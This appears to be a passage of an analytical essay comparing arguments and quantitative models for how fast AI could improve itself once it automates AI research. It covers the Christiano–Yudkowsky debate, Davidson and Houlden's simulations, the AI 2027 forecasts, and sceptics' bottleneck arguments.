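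This argument has two gaps. First, a model could have access to human knowledge for years and then abruptly become much better at using it, although the fairly steady improvement of language models so far makes that less likely. Second, the stock of knowledge stays roughly fixed only until AIs start adding substantially to it. After that, better AI would produce more knowledge for the next AI to learn from, and the loop that drove human history could start again.

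### Smooth does not mean slow

None of these arguments implies that AI will take decades to transform the world. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares rapid AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slope is still very steep. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano's version of a continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

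Christiano's reasoning about the handover from human to AI researchers shows how a rise can be both smooth and fast. If AI could improve itself far faster than humans could improve it, it would already have overtaken them earlier, when it was only about as fast as they were. He therefore expects the pace of progress at the handover to be close to the pace just before it.

Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress every year, while AI contributes an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution each year. Total progress per year over the first six years is then 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. AI matches the human contribution in the fourth year and exceeds it from the fifth, but the yearly total never jumps suddenly.

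A gradual rise can still become extremely fast. Christiano expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year while humans did the research, and about every six months once AI did most of it. After that, each doubling would take less time than the last. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into a single year, though real limits would prevent this. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much AI will have changed the world before this final stage begins than about the stage itself.

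Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Pope, too, names two developments that could make takeoff fast. The first is AI that contributes to AI research. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around when AI contributes more to it than people do. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, so he thinks we should base our expectations here on evidence from AI development rather than on human history.

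The second development is AI that seeks out its own training data. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering might quickly cycle between gathering and analysing biological data, and leave human scientists far behind. This resembles culture more closely, since each round of learning builds on the last. Pope expects limits to how far an AI can get by refining the data it already has, because a new field usually requires new experiments. He also expects both developments to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

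### What the arguments predict

If Christiano is right, the qualities that developers and customers care about most should improve along trends that people can extrapolate. AI should take years to move through the human range on many tasks, and it should make a lot of money before it can replace AI researchers. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with large effects on programming well before any AI took over. If an approach with little funding went from almost useless to ahead of everything else within months, that would be strong evidence against his view.

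Years of smooth progress would give only limited support to the case for a gradual rise, because Yudkowsky's view also allows for them. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI had become very important within ten years without anything like AGI, and Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. His prediction concerns what happens after AI crosses a threshold, so progress before that point can't settle which view is right.

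Language models have access to human culture, so this argument predicts that their capabilities will rise steadily for as long as human writing supplies most of what they learn. A sudden, large jump in capability across many fields would be evidence against it, if the model was trained on much the same text as earlier ones with only slightly more computing power. The argument makes no particular prediction once AIs supply much of the new knowledge themselves.

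Pope's account conflicts most directly with Soares's. Soares expects an AI to master subjects far removed from its training, because good reasoning carries over from one field to another. Pope thinks people became capable in so many fields because science gradually gave each generation more to learn from. He expects an AI's abilities to spread in a similar way, as its data comes to cover more subjects. If an AI suddenly became skilled in a field where it had no relevant data, that would favour Soares's view. Such cases are hard to find, because the text used to train language models already covers nearly everything people have studied. The clearest tests would come from subjects about which people have recorded almost nothing.

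## The case for a compressed takeoff: AI automates AI research

Christiano and Pope both expect progress to accelerate once AI contributes more to AI research than people do. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and the AI Futures Project have tried to calculate by how much. On their view, companies keep making the kind of improvements they make now, and at some point the improved AI starts doing the next round of research. Several years of progress might then happen in one, even without a new kind of AI or a sudden jump in ability.

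### A loop without a jump

Eth and Davidson make the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from full automation, when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, and assume that the stock of chips then stays fixed. It would probably keep growing in reality, but the assumption isolates the effect of software. They use "software" to mean everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If software progress then keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

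Full automation would first greatly increase the amount of research labour. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worked on AI software at the time, most of whom were not trying to improve the most advanced systems.

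The first AI to match human researchers may need a great deal of compute to run, though. If it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and their rough guess was that automated researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

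They use a toy model to show why progress might not keep accelerating after this first boost. Each AI writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down in this case, even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

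Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers and take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but here the number of AIs grows faster than the difficulty does. Doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling provides twice as many AIs to write them. Good's argument didn't compare the growth in difficulty with the growth in the number of AIs.

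### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have adapted it to AI. If A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, efficiency rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time get about 1.5 times as much done. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve by about 30%.

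With a fixed number of researchers, growth would therefore slow down. Jones's explanation for steady growth in the human economy was that the number of researchers kept rising. A human discovery produces more scientists only indirectly and slowly, by helping to support a larger population. In AI the link is direct, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research, then L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

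dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) as long as C stays fixed. More efficient software supplies more labour, which raises the growth rate through λ, and it leaves harder problems, which lower the growth rate through β. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1.

Researchers can measure the ratio r before AI takes over the research. While people do the research, growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means each doubling of research effort goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 in Eth and Davidson's sense and 1.1 in Ord's.

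In that example, λ−β is 0.1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 0.933 times as long. Even an endless series of these doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. If β is 0.7 instead, λ−β is −0.1 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. Efficiency still rises without limit in the equation, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The table measures time in multiples of the first doubling's length.

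| | λ−β = 0.1 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Total improvement after 3 units | 9-fold | 8-fold | 7-fold |
| After 7 units | 560-fold | 128-fold | 59-fold |
| After 14 units | about a trillionfold | 16,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| After 15 units | infinite | 33,000-fold | 1,500-fold |

A small difference in the exponents eventually makes an enormous difference to the result, but early on the three cases look much the same. After three units they range only from sevenfold to ninefold, so telling them apart would take very good measurements. People watching the first few months of an automated research programme might not know whether they were seeing an explosion or a slowdown.

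Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to become infinitely capable. Some limit that the equation leaves out will stop the curve before it reaches infinity, but the equation could still describe much of the rise before then. He also shows that the infinite result depends on treating improvement as continuous, even though each turn of the loop takes time.

The value of r doesn't determine how quickly the loop speeds up or slows down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 3, the first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. That example ignores duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.1, r would still be 3, but the four doublings after the first would take 26, 23, 20 and 17 days.

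A loop that slows down can still produce rapid progress for a while. In another of their examples, r is only 0.7, and the five doublings after automation take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement within ten months. By their very rough comparison, leading AI systems were improving about as much each year in early 2025, with the help of more chips and more money. The same gain would matter much more starting from AI that could already replace human researchers.

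### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Eth and Davidson thought progress was at least fairly likely to accelerate after full automation, but they didn't estimate in detail how far it would go. Davidson and Houlden tried to do so in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model has three main parameters: how much faster software progress becomes at full automation, whether it then accelerates, and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

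They define full automation as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much research labour, but their median guess is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast, because experiments also need chips and the supply of chips stays fixed. In a simple version of their model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, for a total of about 15.

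Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up when asked for the total, but 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easiest improvements before full automation.

They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, based mainly on image recognition data and several large adjustments. They counted labour as half of the research input and computing power for experiments as the other half, which halves the effect of λ. With their median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the comparison is between 0.3 and 0.25. Each doubling would at first take about 97% as long as the last, a weaker acceleration than in the first column of the table.

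The third parameter is the ceiling, which they placed 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated research system. In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. The median explosion therefore accelerates gently, then slows down long before software reaches the ceiling.

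Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. They assume that better software and more computing power contributed equally to progress in that period, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At least three years of overall progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of overall progress happened within one year in 18%.

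For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. Progress 30 times as fast for a year would need about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement in software, nearly twice the upper end of the authors' range for how far software can improve. They think such rapid progress would require a new paradigm that brings large advances without large increases in effective compute.

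The initial speed-up accounts for much of the main result. Davidson and Houlden spread it evenly from 2 to 32 on a logarithmic scale, which gives it a 60% chance of being above 6. Making three years of overall progress in one year requires software progress at six times the old pace. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, the chance of this would therefore be about 60%, close to the 57% they found in their simulations. The feedback matters more over shorter periods. A constant pace would give only about a 21% chance of three years' progress in four months, about half of what the simulations gave.

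They also allowed for the time it takes to retrain each new model, which barely changed the results. When they let AI's contribution build up over five years instead of arriving all at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They think this was because they had also chosen more favourable values for r and the ceiling.

### How much is guesswork

A simulation like this can make guesses look like measurements. The 57% is how often the simulation produces a certain result when its inputs are drawn from ranges the authors chose, and nobody knows whether those ranges are wide enough. The weakest input is the ceiling, because several parts of that estimate are little more than informed guesses about how far a learning algorithm could surpass the brain. The authors give no strong reason why those gains couldn't be much larger. *The software intelligence explosion debate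 needs experiments* argues more broadly that empirical work on the question has so far relied on flawed data and models, including Jones's equation.

Davidson and Houlden largely concede this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They do stand by the general picture, in which progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm.

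These three claims are not equally secure. Three years of progress needs about three orders of magnitude, well below even their lowest ceiling, so raising the ceiling would hardly affect that claim. Ten years of progress needs about ten orders of magnitude, near the middle of their range, so the 18% depends heavily on where the ceiling is. The 30-fold limit depends on it even more.

Some of their other assumptions probably make the result too slow and others too fast. They assume computing power stops growing after full automation, although companies would almost certainly keep adding chips. On the other hand, they assume nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or even to understand them. They also assume each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as the last one did, although better AI may need expensive new training data.

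A deeper problem is that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into a number of extra researchers, so an AI with better ideas counts as a larger team of AIs with ordinary ones. They base the exchange rate on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how much more productive abler people are, and it may not hold far beyond the human range. Yudkowsky's remark that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output applies here. Ord notes that a model in which A stands only for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as a kind of lower bound, because AIs could also choose to make themselves smarter whenever that helped more.

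### The AI 2027 forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out four milestones in the rise of AI capabilities. They guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then guessed how many times faster software research would go with the AI available at each milestone. Their dates assume the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

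| Milestone | Median date | Research speed-up | Time to next milestone with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The second gap, for example, would take 19 years of human-only research to cross. At 25 times human speed, that work would take about nine months, and at 250 times, four weeks. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 as the AIs improve, and the median result is about four months. Over all three gaps, more than a century of human-only research shrinks to about 13 months. This century is not comparable with Davidson and Houlden's years of progress, because it is how long the research would take a team that never grew or got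 more chips.

The estimated speed-ups account for delays in the research process. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI at the first milestone would make coding about 100 times as fast but software research as a whole only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They expected larger speed-ups later, when AI also took over interpreting results and choosing what to try.

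Their 80% intervals are very wide. The interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years of human-only work, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

They also did not write the scenario to match a finished forecast. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that changing the scenario's takeoff speed would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so they made few changes. The forecast influenced how far apart they placed the milestones, but otherwise it mostly explained reasoning they had already used. The agreement between the scenario and the forecast is therefore not much evidence for either. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and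 Lifland's median.

### The revised forecast

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a new model, which gave a slower median takeoff. It focuses on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less, because a project has a limited number of chips for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the group expects it to drive any software intelligence explosion.

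In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to software research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, with Lifland's inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the 2025 forecast.

This change of direction took eight months and came mainly from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. No one had yet observed a fully automated research programme, so neither estimate rested on direct evidence. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when AI would automate coding. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs.

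Takeoff could still be fast even if the loop would slow down on research taste alone, because the supply of chips also grows in the new model. That model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. His forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. More than a quarter of his 60% comes from judgement he applied after the simulation.

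In 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model again, to allow for the training needed before better software can produce a better AI. This made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. Kokotajlo and Lifland again adjusted their own forecasts towards a faster takeoff. A third forecaster adjusted his by capping the length of many simulated takeoffs, to allow for AI's help with making chips, and by giving a quarter of them a minimum length of six months, in case real research has delays that aren't in the equations.

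The group also compared events with the original scenario and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75%, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. The comparison covers only the period before that milestone, when people still direct the research, so it can't show whether later doublings would get shorter or longer. Both groups' central estimates are close to a constant doubling time. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, progress accelerates slightly at first, while in the AI Futures Project's it slows unless more chips or better coding compensate.

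## The case for a slow takeoff: bottlenecks outside the machine

Davidson and the AI Futures Project model better AI as a larger, faster or more skilful research team, and then calculate how much sooner its discoveries would come. Sceptics doubt that progress depends so heavily on the researchers' abilities. People transformed their technology while their brains hardly changed, so on this view individual intelligence was never the main limit on human progress. People also had to test their ideas, draw on knowledge held by thousands of others, and persuade everyone else to change how they worked. AI that thinks faster would still have to wait for these steps.

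These sceptics expect AI to keep advancing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go, and the sceptics mostly dispute the speed. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who has worked on training open language models, predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

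### A loop too weak to sustain itself

In his September 2026 essay, Naam accepts that AI already helps build better AI, but argues that, on the best data available, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Suppose a loop has a strength of 1 when each gain in capability leads to another of the same size. Naam's estimate would then put the present loop at 0.1 to 0.2. A gain of 10 points would lead to a further 1 to 2 points, then 0.1 to 0.4, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5. AI would be improving itself, but each gain would be much smaller than the last, so there would be no explosion, just as a chain reaction dies out in a reactor with *k* far below 1.

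Naam cites OpenAI data that, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, show AI automating only short chunks of the research process. Naam also compares measured progress with AI 2027 and with benchmark results, and concludes that real research is harder than either suggests. Benchmark tasks are already defined and have a known scoring method, whereas a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing next.

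Smith's other arguments concern diminishing returns. Each increase in AI's abilities speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Developers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work he also describes, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

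The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. One of his examples is computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by one estimate research productivity fell 18-fold over that period.

The same figures can also support a fast takeoff. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which would put *r* at around 5, far above the threshold of 1. Chip research did get much harder, but if the chips had been able to do the research themselves, their abilities would have grown faster than the difficulty.

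Naam also saw no sign of a runaway acceleration, and this part of his case has since been challenged the most. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one, mostly thanks to AI, although Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Garicano and Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has accelerated. Naam's main claim could still be true, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. He says that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

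### Thinking is only one input

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl showed why adding processors to a computer eventually stops helping. Some steps in a program have to happen one after another, and extra processors can't shorten them. If these steps make up a share *s* of the original running time, and the rest goes *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, no matter how large *k* becomes. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the law in this form.

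Suppose a research project takes ten months, with eight spent thinking and programming and two spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months. At 100 times the speed, it takes just under 2.1 months. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the two months of waiting would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

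| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | If the rest goes 100 times as fast | If the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

People who expect a compressed takeoff accept this arithmetic. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's first milestone, coding 100 times as fast makes research only five times as fast, which fits Amdahl's law if AI can't speed up about 19% of research. Their later milestones require that share to shrink to at most 4% for research to go 25 times as fast, 0.4% for 250 times and 0.05% for 2,000 times.

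Lambert applies the law to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents working at once. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AIs that manage other AIs to run into the same problem soon. Similar models also tend to find similar solutions, so the more of them are added, the more they repeat each other. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

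Davidson and Houlden already discount extra research labour heavily, so Lambert's objection is partly about the size of the discount.

### Feedback that takes time or has no score

AI can make rapid progress by trial and error on research with a clear target, such as getting more computation out of a chip or lowering a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). But in *State of play of AI progress*, a response to AI 2027, Lambert (2025) argues that progress on such targets is no longer the main limit on training better models. Much of the work concerns data, and researchers do it by looking through examples, forming hunches and committing to training runs they can't fully justify in advance.

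Lambert gives an example from his work on a model called Tülu 3. A small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He regards this as a lucky find that steadily optimizing a score would not have produced.

Rapidly rising benchmark results don't change his view, because companies train toward popular benchmarks and pay for practice data that looks almost identical. In 2026 he added that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which a developer has to gain without damaging the model's other abilities.

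AI systems get worse feedback in the real world than inside a computer. AlphaGo far surpassed human players in an environment that consisted only of the game of Go. A system that acts in the real world faces changing conditions and may need constant retraining just to maintain its performance. Lambert expects progress there to resemble robotics, which he calls a "slow grind".

Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The evidence offered is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is rather weak, because patent numbers also depend on the law and on which industries are growing, and Lambert concedes that it may be an extreme case.

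One of Lambert's supporting points is out of date. In 2025 he could ask why models with so much human knowledge had made no discoveries. By autumn 2026, according to a passage by Patel that Smith quotes, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Lambert could answer that a proof is the kind of result AI can check. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can test whether a change made a model better. Lambert doubts that they can measure this with any quick test.

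### Knowledge spread across people and institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to inferring an explosion from the share of research tasks that AI performs. In a September 2026 note, he distinguishes delegating a task to AI from automating it, and automating tasks from automating the whole process. Even a fully automated process might not speed up progress, and faster progress would not necessarily lead to recursive self-improvement or an explosion.

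He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize. For instance, someone has to notice that two teams are solving versions of the same problem, or that a measure everyone relies on has stopped being useful. A company's employees can collectively know how to do such things without any one of them being able to write it all down.

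Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write almost all of their code, and a year earlier many people expected this to make output explode and engineers obsolete. He reports that teams release software moderately faster, that the benefit to users remains unclear, and that companies still need engineers. AI may speed up AI research more than this, since some research results, such as a cheaper training run, are easier to measure than whether an app has become more useful.

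Science as a whole could also slow down while individual scientists speed up. Narayanan calls this the "production-progress paradox" and says it describes recent science by most measures. AI could make it worse if everyone consults the same few models and their ideas become more alike. Human culture benefits from having many separate traditions, but a million copies of one model start out the same. Developers could make the copies differ by giving them different training or instructions.

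Institutions also decide who gets resources. Lambert doubts that companies will let AIs freely spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so he expects people to keep choosing between projects. This objection is much weaker if the AIs are good researchers. A commenter on his 2025 essay pointed out that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year. AIs that made it fall much faster would save more computing power than they used.

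### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" to contrast it with the view of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. A normal technology in their sense can still have an enormous impact, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

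New technologies like AI usually take decades to change an economy, because organizations have to change too. Factories gained fairly little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around the motors. A company that adopts AI may likewise have to change its jobs, rules and legal responsibilities before it benefits much.

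Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect the economy to lag behind AI, but it matters less for how quickly AI itself improves. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two questions and suggests that better AI will do less to remove barriers to adoption than people often assume. Slow adoption would hold back capabilities mainly if AI companies needed more customers, chips or experience of real jobs to improve their models.

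In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal-technology view as correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not losing sleep" over it. He also argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. So the comparison with electricity can't rule out a fast takeoff, because it applies only if there isn't one. Narayanan needs his separate argument that the bottlenecks are external and would remain even if AI could improve itself.

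### Whether AI can shrink the wait

The main reply to the sceptics is that the limit set by Amdahl's law rises if the slow share of the work shrinks. If AI cut that share from 20% to 4%, by choosing experiments better or learning as much from smaller ones, the maximum speed-up would rise from five times to 25 times. Forethought made a similar argument, that AI researchers could plausibly find ways around limited computing power and long training runs.

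The reader who replied to Lambert expects a rapid software intelligence explosion, and made a similar point about hunches and messy data. He agreed that automating programming would bring only a modest speed-up, perhaps threefold. The larger speed-ups in AI 2027 come once AI is better than people at the whole job, including the parts Lambert considers hard to automate. He guessed that people working without AI's help could get from fully automated programming to that point in three to ten years. His main reason was that the field had gone from AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, to GPT-4 in about ten years.

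Lambert answered that large speed-ups in research come from computing power rather than ability. He also rejected the fivefold speed-up from automated programming, which he thought the rest of the forecast depended on. His own account of the field partly supports him, since researchers had far more computing power by the time of GPT-4. But it doesn't show what much better researchers could have done with the same chips.

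Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) pairs it with Gustafson's law, which is based on the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose waiting takes up 20% of a researcher's day, and AI gets ten times as much done in the other 80%. The day's output is then 8.2 times as large (0.2 + 8), compared with a 3.6-fold speed-up for a fixed project. An AI could analyse each experiment more thoroughly and plan the next one more carefully. But ten times as much analysis of one result rarely brings ten times as much knowledge, so the true gain is probably between the two figures.

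Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds to the usual growth model a limit on how much research can usefully go on in parallel. An explosion then depends both on whether research gets harder faster than extra effort helps and on how quickly new technology raises that limit. If the limit rises slowly, an explosion could be delayed even if *r* is above 1 in the historical data.

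The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually reaches a limit. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market saturated. Evolution has improved some of its own mechanisms, such as how animals choose mates, without setting off runaway improvement. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks growth could continue forever, and these examples don't show whether AI would reach its limit just above human ability or far beyond it.

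### Tests the sceptics have offered

Lambert proposed watching how AI companies divide their computing power between research and inference, which means running finished models for customers. If a little more research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research. He instead expects research's share to fall relative to inference.

A falling share would be only weak evidence for Lambert's view, because customers' payments also fund later research, and returns could change once AI does the research. It would be stronger evidence against his view if a company turned away paying customers to free up chips for its AI researchers, or if an AI came up with a new approach as important as the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, since Lambert doubts that automated optimization will produce one.

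Naam's view would be hard to defend if new measurements showed the loop to be five to ten times stronger than he estimated, or if progress kept accelerating while spending on chips and staff did not. Outsiders could recognize the second result more easily because they wouldn't have to agree on how to measure the loop.

Narayanan expects no discontinuity even if AI performs 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, because people will still be needed for the work between tasks. Anthropic's chart offers a way to check this as the share of the company's work that AI performs at the second-highest level of autonomy rises towards 100%. The share at the highest level was still zero in September 2026. A sharp jump in the pace of research as either share neared 100% would be strong evidence against his prediction.

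## What the human transition to culture shows

Most of the positions so far rely on an interpretation of human history. Yudkowsky attributes the jump in human capabilities to better brains, Christiano and Pope explain it through culture and what selection favoured, and the sceptics point out that technology changed while brains hardly did. Psychologists and archaeologists have been testing similar claims for decades, and their evidence does not fit any of these interpretations neatly.

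### Culture or individual intelligence

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared children with apes in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, and their results support the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes. The social tasks concerned learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else sees or intends. The hypothesis predicts that children will lead mainly on the social tasks, whereas if they had greater general intelligence, they should lead by a similar amount on both kinds.

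| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling which tools would work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The largest gap between children and apes was in copying. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes a task in which apes bit a tube and tried to break it to get the food inside, while children did what the experimenter had just shown them.

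The tie on the physical tasks is harder to interpret. Children beat chimpanzees at most tasks that required working out a cause before acting, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human skill might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's view. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, much further through their development than the human toddlers, so the study can't show how far an adult human who grew up without culture would outdo an adult chimpanzee.

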